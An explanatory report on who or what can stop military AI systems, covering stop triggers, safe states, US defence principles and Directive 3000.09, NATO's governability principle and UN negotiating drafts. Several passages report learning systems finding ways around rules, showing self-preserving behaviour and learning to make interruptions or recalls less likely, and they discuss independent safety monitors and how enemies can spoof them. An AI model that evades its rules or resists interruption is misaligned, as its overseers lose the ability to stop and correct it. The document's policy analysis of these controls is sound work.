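# Human versus automated disengagement of military AI systems

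## What does it mean to stop a military AI system, and who or what can do it?

Human and automated disengagement are two ways of stopping a military artificial intelligence (AI) system that starts behaving in ways its users did not intend. The system may be a weapon that selects its own targets, a drone that flies itself, or software that recommends targets to a commander. Armed forces widely accept that they must be able to stop such systems, and the US Department of Defense and NATO both list this ability under "governability". There is much less agreement on who or what should stop them. A person can order the system to stop, the system can halt itself when one of its own checks fails, or a separate program can monitor it and intervene. The *AI Principles* of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, allow for both human and automated disengagement, but most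 other statements of principle mention neither.

### Breaking off and switching off

"Stop" can refer to two different acts, and a loitering munition shows the difference. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes this weapon as a missile that can stay in the air for some time, identify a target and then attack it. Because it waits before it strikes, its crew can reconsider. The War Zone's *Flying a Suicide Drone From the Back of a Marine Corps UH-1* reports that US Marines practised this over San Clemente Island, California, where a helicopter crew directed attack-and-abort runs. A munition that breaks off its run and goes back to circling has *disengaged*. That attack has ended, but the system is still on, armed and able to attack something else a minute later.

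*Deactivation* goes further and takes a system or weapon out of operation, temporarily or permanently. For example, in Shephard's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions*, an official of the manufacturer Teledyne FLIR said that the mechanical fuze on its Rogue 1 munition lets the operator disarm the munition during or after flight and recover it, and that a visual indicator shows when a soldier can safely approach.

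Whether to break off the attack or deactivate the munition depends on what went wrong. If a civilian truck has driven up beside the target, the munition is working properly and breaking off is enough. If the munition's software has mistaken the truck for the target, breaking off leaves faulty software in control of a live warhead, and it may make the same mistake again. Deactivation removes that danger but takes the weapon out of use, at least until someone with the authority to restart it does so.

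### Three triggers

A stop's trigger is whatever sets it off. With a *human trigger*, a person decides at the time to stop the system. With a *self-trigger*, the system starts the stop based on its own checks, timers or limits. If a soldier sets a twenty-minute limit before launch and the munition stops when the time runs out, that is a self-trigger, because the munition's timer set off the stop and the soldier made no decision at that point. A *supervisory trigger* comes from a separate automated process that monitors the system. The term *automatic trigger* covers both self-triggers and supervisory triggers.

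Safety engineers describe a supervisory design in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), borrowing it from a standard for unmanned aircraft. A complex function, perhaps one that learns, flies the aircraft. A simpler and better-proven safety monitor checks its behaviour, and recovery functions that behave predictably stand ready to keep the aircraft within bounds. The attraction lies in the separation. A system that checks itself may rely on the same camera and the same software that have just gone wrong. (A monitor that reads the same camera has the same weakness, so separation comes in degrees.)

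The guide is neutral on whether a human or software should control an unmanned system. It calls either one a "control entity", but only a human control entity is an "operator". A "command entity", who is always human, sits above the control entity and can authorise it or withdraw that authorisation. Software may therefore control the system and order a stop, but only if a person has authorised it.

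### The four steps of a stop

Stopping a military AI system involves four steps, and a single stop can be partly human and partly automated. A person sets a limit in advance, such as a time, an area or a class of target. A person or machine then detects that the system has crossed the limit, a person or machine decides to stop it, and a mechanism carries out the decision.

| Example | Sets the limit | Detects the crossing | Decides | Carries it out |
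|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sees a civilian truck on the screen and waves the munition off | Person | Person, through the munition's camera | Person | Machine, on a radio command |
| Munition reports that it has left its area and asks for instructions | Person | Machine | Person | Machine |
| Timer runs out and the munition ends its attack | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Safety monitor finds the aircraft out of bounds and hands over to a recovery function | Person | Separate machine | Separate machine | Separate machine |

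A trigger is called human or automatic based only on who or what decides to stop the system. The munition that prompts its operator for instructions has a human trigger, although the operator might never have noticed the problem without the machine. Every automatic trigger in the table originates with a person.

US policy permits more than one of these arrangements for the same weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must either terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The limit and its detection are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the machine or a person makes the decision. The Defense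 Innovation Board described a similar choice for systems operating outside their intended use, with either a "reach-back" to a human operator or a halt, depending on the particulars of each system.

People and machines can also share the work of stopping a system in less obvious ways. The Department of Defense's safety guide advises that an operator's approval of a target should expire automatically after a time suited to the mission.

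When a timer or threshold triggers a stop, a program is only comparing one number with another. The judgement was made earlier by whoever chose the number, perhaps months before and without seeing the situation in which it would apply. An operator who decides at the time can at least look at the situation, if there is a picture and enough time to examine it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A *false stop* halts a system that was working as intended. A *missed stop* is a failure to stop a system that should have been stopped. People and machines can make either error. For any given means of detection, a tighter limit catches more real faults but also halts more working systems. Only better detection or better judgement reduces both errors at once.

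The same tension affects switch design. In one example in the safety guide, an abort switch requires two independent actions in a fixed sequence, so that nobody triggers it by accident. The second action takes time, so the engineers also want a common and efficient layout that lets the operator complete both actions before the mishap happens.

The Department of Defense's directive appears to make a false stop a failure, though it does not address that case. It counts a loss of intended functionality as a failure. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

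### Why "off" is not always safe

Stopping a military AI system can leave it on the ground, in a holding pattern, or powered up but unable to fire. The *safe state* is the condition that designers or commanders choose because it does the least harm. Switching the system off is often not the least harmful option.

A warship may have a defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The crew can safely switch it off in harbour. Suppose, however, that several missiles are approaching the ship at sea when the system begins to track an object it cannot classify, and an automatic monitor shuts the whole system down. The shutdown prevents one possible wrong shot, but it also leaves the crew unprotected for the few seconds in which they need the system. Directive 3000.09 has a category for such defences, which are meant for "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that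 leave almost no time to respond or that come in overwhelming numbers. A better safe state might be for the system to keep defending against the clear threats, hold fire on the unclassified object and leave that one decision to an operator.

The munition has a similar problem. If a stop cuts its motor over a town, it falls on the town with its warhead. Flying on to empty ground would do less harm, if its navigation still works.

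The Department of Defense's safety guide contains two conflicting definitions of a safe state. The glossary defines it as a state in which a system can do no harm to humans or other entities, while the main text defines it as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the operational mode and environment. The engineers illustrate the main-text definition with the condition "weapons armed", which is not safe during transport but is safe when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". Only the main-text definition allows a warship to count as safe while able to defend itself, because the glossary definition rules out every armed state.

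If safety depends on the situation, no single safe state will do, and someone must choose one in advance for each situation the system may meet. The guide recommends that designers include an abort function that moves the system to a safe state, and also a preconfigured safe state for failures that affect safety. But a preset state that suits a peaceful passage may be the worst choice under attack, so an automatic trigger has to establish which situation the system is in. The guide also advises treating an unmanned system as unsafe, even after the order has been sent, until someone or something can verify that it has reached its safe state.

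### When a person is in a position to stop a weapon

A person can trigger a stop only while supervising the system over a working link. Whether those conditions hold depends on the weapon and how its owners use it. Weapons are usually classified by the human's role in choosing targets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the Pentagon's categories to the popular phrases. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop", engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator monitors it and can halt an engagement. With the human "out of the loop", the operator has no further role once the weapon is active. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably belongs in this last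 group, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by whether anyone can stop them. Its semi-autonomous, or human-in-the-loop, category includes "fire and forget" missiles because a person picks the target before launch. After launch, there may be nobody who can call the missile back. A supervised weapon that chooses its own targets can therefore be easier to stop than a missile whose target a human chose.

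A person can stop a weapon remotely only while a communications link reaches it. INSS's *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* reports that some loitering munitions have no communications after launch. The longest-ranged can fly about 2,500 kilometres, but ground communication reaches only about 200. Beyond that distance, unless something relays the signal, whatever triggers a stop has to be on board. Remote control can also end at a particular stage of flight. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, piloted it for most of its flight but had to give up control at the final dive, Just Security reports.

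Who can stop a military AI system depends on policy as well as engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the operator "in the loop". A change of orders could remove that step without any modification to the drone.

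The American categories may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Secretary of Defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary expressing concern about any rapid revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

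### Four tests for a trigger

The first test of any trigger is whether detecting a problem, deciding to stop the system and carrying out the stop together take less time than the damage takes to happen. The time available depends on the harm, and may be minutes when a surveillance drone drifts off course or seconds when a warship is under missile attack. The Department of Defense uses a similar relative standard when it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one in which the operator can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

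Reliability depends on how often a trigger fails to stop the system when it should (a missed stop) or stops it when it shouldn't (a false stop), and on whether the system reaches its safe state after the order is sent. Operators and programs can both make these two errors, so they can be compared. Which error is more harmful depends on the setting. A missed stop is worse over a town, while a false stop may be worse on a warship.

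A weapon's faults, unlike those in ordinary engineering, may be caused deliberately by an enemy, so its resistance to manipulation needs a separate test. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing (sending false signals), decoys and cyber-attacks, as well as malfunctions and human error. An enemy can jam the link to prevent a human from stopping the weapon, so that it goes on to hit the wrong target, or feed its sensors false readings to trigger an automatic stop and take it out of the fight.

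Accountability concerns whether investigators can later identify a person who is answerable for a stop or the failure to stop. The Defense Innovation Board accepted that scale, time and cost prevent humans from being in the loop all the time, but insisted that humans are still "the responsible agents for AI systems". That person is easy to identify when a human controls the trigger, even if he or she had only four seconds and poor information. When the trigger is automatic, investigators have to trace responsibility to whoever set the limit and to the commander who deployed the system with that limit in place.

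## What do United States texts say about who may stop a system?

The main American statement on stopping military AI is the one-sentence "governable" principle. In October 2019 an advisory board added words about who or what could trigger a stop, and the Pentagon left them out when it adopted the principle in February 2020. The Pentagon's rules for weapons are more detailed, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of them.

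### The "off switch question"

The Defense Innovation Board was responding to a 2018 request from Defense Secretary Jim Mattis. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the request to a revolt at Google, where some 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to identify suspected militants. The board consulted for 15 months and received statements from several groups. One of them, the Arms Control Association, wanted both human control over all weapons and automatic deactivation of autonomous systems that lost contact with their operators.

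The draft that the Defense Innovation Board took to its public meeting on 31 October 2019 did not specify human or automated disengagement. As printed in FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*, it called for AI systems with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". Literally, this means that the AI system itself must have the ability, which could describe a system that switches itself off or one built so that somebody else can switch it off. The Breaking Defense reporter read the draft as suggesting that military AI should diagnose its own faults, and thought this was beyond the AI of the time. Milo Medin, a board member and Google vice president, said that the draft had also allowed for a human to stop the system.

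The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that deliberations "swirled around" the "off switch question". Seven members did most of the talking, including the chairman, Eric Schmidt. By Medin's account, Danny Hillis pressed the point hardest. The board then unanimously approved the principles, changing the draft's "disengage or deactivate" to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The minutes name the speakers but do not give their arguments, which are known mainly from what members told the press.

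Hillis, a co-founder of the firm Applied Invention, was worried about systems that change their own behaviour. According to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, he said that the AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules" and that some of what they evolved was "kind of self-preserving". He considered this one of the most dangerous potential aspects of AI, and wanted a reliable off switch that a human operator could trigger by hand or that could trigger automatically. His concern is a reason not to rely only on a system to stop itself, because a system that can learn to evade a rule might also learn to evade a check it runs on itself, and a person or a separate machine is harder to get around.

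Medin wanted the Pentagon to be able to detect problems and turn systems off automatically, by deliberately simple means. He told Breaking Defense that conventional software with fixed if-then rules could monitor the more capable, less predictable program, or a hardware cut-out could make certain actions physically impossible. The reporter's example was the gear on early fighter planes that stopped the machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way. This is a supervisory trigger, or close to one, and it suits cases where engineers can describe in advance what the system must never do. Medin thought cyber operations were much harder, because the military cannot limit a system's scope there as it can in the physical world.

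Michael McQuade, vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, said the wording was neutral on whether a human, an ordinary automated system or another AI controls the off switch. In his view, the principle was about having a way to detect when a system is doing something it was not meant to do.

Accounts differ on why the board added the words. Medin said that the draft already covered humans but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". FedScoop describes the addition as a clarification that either people or automatic functions should be able to deactivate a system. According to Klare, some members argued that the draft left too much to chance. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* calls the phrase a compromise over whether to require explicitly that humans have a way to stop a system. These accounts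 could all be true, but a clarification would have changed nothing of substance, while a compromise would mean that somebody had wanted a firmer guarantee of human control and did not get it.

The board's final text contains no such guarantee, because the "or" in "human or automated disengagement" allows either one. A munition that only a timer can stop satisfies the text, and so does one that only a radio command can stop. Schmidt told reporters that there was a line, involving "human control, human responsibility", that should not be crossed, but the principle does not require that a human be able to switch a system off.

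### Why the board did not demand a universal off switch

In footnote 85 of the supporting document to the principles, the Defense Innovation Board explains why it did not require that people be able to disable every AI system completely. The board accepted that AI systems might behave in undesirable ways that other systems do not. One of its examples was a "flash crash", a term from financial markets for a sudden collapse that can happen when automated systems react to one another. It wrote that whether to design AI systems that can be disabled completely was "worth discussing". However, it also wrote that the Pentagon might already use non-AI systems that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the Pentagon. The board added that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable", and said it framed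 the principle as it did because of this mix of considerations.

The comparison with existing weapons is a good argument for missiles, because a missile in flight will hit something or run out of fuel fairly soon, whether or not anyone can recall it. The argument is much weaker for a system that stays on for weeks and keeps learning. Such a system can keep doing damage until someone is able to stop it, and by then it may be behaving in ways its testers never saw. The board mentioned both considerations but wrote one sentence to cover both kinds of system.

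The body of the document recommends "safe interruptibility" where appropriate, meaning that operators can interrupt a system without bad side effects. This is difficult with systems that continue to learn, because they also learn from the interruptions. If a drone's software scores points for completed missions, for instance, every recall means fewer points, and the software may learn behaviour that makes a recall less likely. The board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, which found that agents that learn by trial and error can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions from operators, but it still called the problem "no easy task". For large systems made up of other systems, it advised designs that isolate a fault or fail gracefully.

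The board wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something" and must detect when they have left the domain they were built for. Without this ability, a system will trigger neither of the board's two responses, a halt or a "reach-back" to an operator. The board thought the ability important for high-risk uses in less mature areas of AI and less important for low-risk uses of mature technology.

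### What the Pentagon adopted

The board could only advise, and Schmidt said on the day that he did not know how the Pentagon would respond. The answer came on 24 February 2020, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. All five of the board's principles survived, with changes to the wording. The changes to "governable" were these:

| Part of the principle | Board, October 2019 | Pentagon, February 2020 |
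|---|---|---|
| Force of the duty | Systems "should be designed and engineered" | The Department "will design and engineer" |
| What it applies to | "DoD AI systems" | "AI capabilities" |
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| The stop | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| What calls for a stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

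The change from "should" to "will" turns advice into a commitment. "Consequences" is broader than the board's phrase, "harm or disruption", since a consequence can be unintended and harmless, but the board explained its phrase and the new text does not. The harm the board meant included harm to the Pentagon's own infrastructure, communications and ability to conduct operations, so a false stop at a bad moment could count.

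Dropping "escalatory" removed the explicit mention of one danger but did not narrow the principle, because "escalatory or other behavior" already covered all unintended behaviour. The board was concerned that American systems could interact with an adversary's and escalate a conflict. Klare notes that arms control specialists cared about this principle because it bears on whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation, above all in a nuclear crisis. A trigger can also easily miss escalation, because each side's system may respond exactly as designed while the exchange as a whole escalates, and a check on one system's behaviour would find nothing wrong.

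The Pentagon dropped "human or automated", which brought the principle very close to the draft that the board had amended in October. The change removed no obligation, because either a human or an automatic trigger could satisfy both the board's text and the Pentagon's. But the adopted sentence no longer makes clear that an automatic trigger is acceptable, or shows that anyone had considered a human one.

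Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said lawyers had made most of the changes so that the language would be appropriate for the department. Air Force Times reported him as saying that the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's recommendations and in places went further. His example was the "traceable" principle, which now requires all "relevant personnel", not only "technical experts", to understand AI. Neither his reported remarks nor the Pentagon's announcement gives a specific reason for removing "human or automated" or "escalatory".

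### The rule for weapons

The "governable" principle applies to all of the Pentagon's AI, in and out of combat. Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapon systems, repeats the principle in full and adds a more exact rule. If a weapon cannot stay within its intended limits, it must terminate the engagement or obtain operator input.

The first version of the Department of Defense directive, from 2012, contained an earlier form of this rule that mentioned only a time frame. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". In 2012 a weapon that could not finish in time had to "seek additional human operator input" before continuing, while in 2023 it has to "obtain" that input. Under the newer wording, a weapon that radios for instructions and gets no reply may not continue. The 2023 version also drops the word "human" here, but this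 makes no difference because the directive defines an operator as a person. The requirement for testing and training is weaker in 2023, when they need only provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, whereas in 2012 they were to "ensure" it.

A weapon that is out of contact cannot get instructions from an operator, so the rule requires it to terminate the engagement without being ordered to. The directive therefore comes close to requiring a self-trigger in any weapon that may lose its link, although it never uses such a term. It does not require one for every fault, because the rule applies when a weapon cannot keep to its limits, and a weapon that promptly attacks the wrong truck inside its permitted area may have kept to all of them. The rule also requires only disengagement, so the weapon may go on to start another engagement.

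Elsewhere, the directive assigns deactivation to people. The interface of every covered weapon must give trained operators "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions", and transparent feedback on the system's status. The Department of Defense does not specify when those procedures must work. A missile that its crew can switch off before launch but not in flight would arguably comply, and the directive plainly means to allow "fire and forget" missiles.

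The Pentagon requires only operator-supervised weapons to let an operator intervene during an attack, even "in the event of a weapon system failure". Autonomous weapons do not have to belong to this class. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they attack only materiel (equipment, not people) and defend crewed platforms, staffed installations or deployed uncrewed vehicles. To qualify, those defending crewed platforms or staffed installations must also be responding to a time-critical or saturation attack.

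The officials check for different kinds of stop at each of the two stages of review. Before development, they verify that the system is designed to terminate an engagement or obtain operator input when it cannot keep to its limits. Before fielding, they verify that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the system, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The underlying rule, which is in a different part of the directive, still applies after a waiver, but these officials need not check whether a given weapon complies with it.

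Much military AI falls outside the directive, which does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons. A surveillance drone, or a program that recommends targets to a commander, is therefore subject to the "governable" sentence but not to the rule on terminating or asking. The exclusion of cyber capabilities covers the field that Medin expected to be hardest.

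### How the safety standard treats an independent safeguard

Neither the principle nor the directive mentions a separate automated process that monitors a weapon and stops it. Such a process appears in the Pentagon's requirements only by reference. The directive requires designers to build in system safety in accordance with MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition of the military's general standard for safety engineering.

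MIL-STD-882E sorts software into five categories by how much control it has over hazardous equipment. In the highest, "autonomous", the software controls the equipment with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention in time to prevent an accident. In the next, "semi-autonomous", the software has control, but there is time for "independent safety mechanisms" to detect the problem and step in. This category also includes software that displays a warning on which an operator must act immediately. The third, "redundant fault tolerant", covers software that issues commands someone or something else must complete, with redundant and independent safeguards against each hazard. Software in the fourth category only supplies safety-related information, and software in the fifth has no bearing on safety.

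These terms have little to do with those in Directive 3000.09, even where the words are the same. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person picks its targets. MIL-STD-882E instead classifies software by whether anything can intervene before an accident. Under that standard, a gun that chooses its own targets could run on "semi-autonomous" software if it had a good enough independent cut-out. The standard also puts an independent mechanism and an alerted operator in the same category, so it is about as neutral between automatic and human triggers as McQuade said the board was.

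Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to set the level of rigour for work on the software. The highest level includes analysis of the code as well as the requirements, architecture and design. If the worst outcome is a severe injury short of death or permanent total disability, moving from the first category to the second lowers the level by one step. If the accident could kill, the level stays at the highest in both categories and drops only in the third. An independent safeguard can therefore reduce the work required, but for lethal hazards a single safeguard does not remove the need to examine the main software thoroughly. That seems right, since the safeguard may itself fail.

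### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days for updating Directive 3000.09, and that period ended on 3 September. By early December, no public copy or reliable report of a new version had been found, although one may exist. Any new wording on termination and deactivation is therefore unknown. The 2023 directive is the last known public version, and it is unclear whether it is still in force.

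The memorandum gives some indication of what a revision might look like. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action can mean stopping a system or updating its software, and the definition does not specify whether a person or a machine does the monitoring.

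The memorandum's definition of robustness may have more effect on stops. Under that definition, a robust system maintains a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The Defense Innovation Board advised that a system outside those conditions should halt or refer back to an operator. The two are compatible if, for example, stopping safely counts as a level of performance. But a program office that reads the memorandum as an instruction to keep going will set looser limits, which would mean fewer false stops and more missed ones.

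The memorandum is much more definite than the earlier texts about who may *not* stop a system. National security agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. The same passage covers material modification "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", but the grammar leaves it unclear whether that exception also applies to disabling. If it does not, a manufacturer could not keep a remote off switch even with the Pentagon's consent. On either reading, a supervisory process that could halt the system from the company's servers would be hard to reconcile with the rule, though the same process under military control would not be.

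### What Congress has asked and required

In a letter dated 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the rewrite and requested answers by 26 June. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from the recommendations of targeting software, and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to push the United States out of its bases abroad, and how it was balancing speed of adoption against the risk of adversaries using manipulation to cause such incidents. His other two questions were whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory and who is responsible for limiting civilian harm.

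According to the letter, the 2023 directive secures the ability to "allow for termination", among other things, but none of the six questions is about whether the rewrite will keep that ability or who would use it.

Congress has also passed laws on the directive, and the Congressional Research Service summarises them. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describing the change and the reasons for it. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The act for 2026 requires notice to Congress of any waiver issued under the directive. A waiver removes the senior officials' check that a weapon will terminate an engagement or ask its operator for input. None of these duties obliges the Pentagon to publish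 anything. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has been largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

Congress was considering more legislation in the summer of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the next defence bill on the day the President signed the memorandum, and that this version would also require the Pentagon to update its directive. The Senate version was more detailed, and it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass its rules on autonomous weapons.

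### What is required, allowed and missing

Taken together, and assuming that the 2023 directive still applies, the American texts give these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Must it be possible to stop a military AI system? | Yes, if it shows unintended behaviour, but no text says by whom |
| Must a weapon end an attack that it cannot keep within its limits? | Yes, unless it obtains further input from its operator |
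| Must a person be able to halt every attack in progress? | No, only attacks by operator-supervised weapons |
| May a weapon stop itself? | Yes, and it has to if it exceeds its limits and cannot reach its operator |
| May a separate automated process stop it? | Nothing forbids this, and the safety standard gives some credit for it |
| May the manufacturer stop it? | No, or at most with the government's approval |
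| Who may restart it? | Neither the principle nor the directive names anyone |

The directive partly addresses the omission in the last row by requiring new testing when engineers change a weapon's software after its initial operational tests. A munition that someone has deactivated and repaired should go through that testing before it returns to use. But if a monitor halts a weapon that has nothing wrong with it, there is no change to test, and the directive does not specify whose permission the crew needs to switch it back on.

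The texts also do not settle what happens when two triggers conflict. For example, the operator may want to keep the warship's missile defences on when its automatic monitor shuts them down during an attack. The directive protects the operator's ability to terminate an engagement, but it has no matching provision for an operator who wants to overrule a stop.

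## What do NATO, allied and international texts say about it?

NATO and the states negotiating at the United Nations have both written texts on stopping military AI, and neither text specifies whether a person or the system itself must stop it. NATO's principle resembles the Pentagon's and does not mention the choice. A UN draft from December 2025 explicitly allows either a weapon that can be deactivated or one that deactivates itself. When governments debated a later version in Geneva in September 2026, they disagreed about whether a person must be able to step in once an attack is under way.

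### NATO's principle

Governability is one of six principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy. The principle commits NATO members to AI applications that allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and let their users detect and avoid effects that nobody intended. If a system does misbehave, members must be able to respond with steps "such as disengagement or deactivation".

The words "such as" make NATO's version weaker than the Pentagon's principle, because they make disengagement and deactivation only examples of steps an ally might take, whereas the Pentagon commits to being able to do one or the other. An ally could arguably comply by sending a drone a software correction, even if it had no way to switch the drone off. That reading is strained for a weapon, since a correction that takes a day cannot stop a munition that is already diving. It is more natural for software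 that recommends targets, because a commander who distrusts the recommendations can ignore them while engineers look for the fault.

The principle refers to people only in the phrase "human-machine interaction", which does not require a human to trigger disengagement. The phrase covers an abort button, but it also covers a screen that shows the operator that the munition has just ended its own attack.

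NATO's later documents build on the same six principles. The revised AI strategy of 2024 recalls them by name. In a separate text on autonomous systems, NATO applies them to systems that use AI and calls them a common baseline for trustworthiness and interoperability (the ability of allied forces to operate together). But the governability principle does not specify what triggers disengagement, so applying it to an autonomous drone does not settle who may stop the drone.

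That leaves the choice to national programmes and to the officials who certify their equipment. The 2021 strategy provides for testing and assurance throughout a system's life, through NATO procedures, national ones or both. One country's certifying authority could require a human to trigger disengagement, while another's could require it to be automatic. Allies can discuss such differences at the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, a forum that NATO (2022) announced in October 2022. The board also helps them put the principles into practice.

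### "And/or": the stop clause in the UN draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which decides by consensus. The group's subject is narrower than NATO's because it doesn't cover surveillance drones or software outside weapon systems.

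The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a running draft dated 18 December, lists five measures by which states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One is to ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner" and/or contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

A state can satisfy this clause with a munition that its operator can switch off by radio, one that switches itself off when a timer runs out, or one that has both features. The phrase "can be deactivated" does not specify who or what does the deactivating, so a separate monitoring program could take the radio operator's place. A weapon that no human can switch off could therefore comply with a measure listed as a way to ensure human control. This is less contradictory than it looks if human control includes choosing the timer's setting before launch, as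 several governments hold.

A more serious gap is that the draft sets no time for self-acting mechanisms, since "in a timely manner" applies only to weapons that someone or something else deactivates. Older treaties on mines include these mechanisms to keep abandoned weapons from killing people long after a battle. They do not prevent a mistaken attack before the mechanism acts. A munition that would destroy itself at one o'clock if it found no target complies with the clause even if it attacks the wrong truck at noon, so the clause does not protect the people in the truck.

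The clause also covers only deactivation. A munition that destroys itself at the end of its flight would comply even if it could not break off an attack. One that can break off an attack but cannot be taken out of operation would not comply. By contrast, Directive 3000.09's rule on exceeded limits requires only disengagement.

Two other measures in the December draft affect automatic triggers, although neither mentions stopping. Under one, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously, which are the limits that a self-trigger needs. Under the other, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly "without human intervention", including through machine learning while it operates. This protects the limits, because if a munition could learn to extend its own twenty-minute time limit,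 its timer might never run out, which is the kind of evasion that worried Danny Hillis. The draft does not require human intervention before a weapon stops.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three drafts later than December's, dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, and the adopted stop clause may differ from the December version. According to a UN transcript, the main changes the chair described on 3 September included revised wording on changes to a weapon's parameters but no change to the measure on deactivation. The group still had a day and a half of negotiations left, however, and the chair moved that evening's discussion of the paragraphs on human control to an informal session.

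### Ireland's proposal and the air-defence objection

The sharpest disagreement over human triggers was about a different paragraph, which dealt with human control in general. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-generated transcript of one afternoon's debate, records the reactions to a proposal from Ireland. Ireland accepted that control need not be constant or direct, but it wanted people to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system".

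If a commander launches a munition and judges ten minutes later that the attack has become unlawful, acting on that judgement means stopping the munition. Read literally, the Irish wording would therefore require that a human be able to stop every lethal autonomous weapon for as long as it operates. American policy requires this only for operator-supervised weapons.

Singapore objected that the proposal was impossible to implement. It gave the example of air defence, where incoming threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in that time. Singapore also thought the wording contradicted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to imply constant human control.

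Finland, which joined NATO in 2023, objected on different grounds and wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said that every weapon, including autonomous ones, reaches a point after which people can no longer abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort it "at any point of the authorized operation".

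Finland made the clearest argument for a self-trigger of any government that afternoon, and it is partly right. A munition that checks its own target can break off after its operator has lost the ability to call it back. But "at any point" is too strong, because a munition a few metres from its target may have no time to turn away. A munition also aborts only for reasons it can detect. If it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, that mistake will not trigger an abort, but an operator looking at the same picture might notice it. Finland's argument shows that an onboard abort can add protection late in an attack, but not that it can replace a human abort earlier on.

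Norway answered Singapore by reading the Irish proposal more narrowly. Norway said that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the outcome of that judgement to the weapon at that moment, but need not control the weapon constantly. It offered an amendment under which people would keep this ability "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances", and cited the duty of constant care to spare civilians in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

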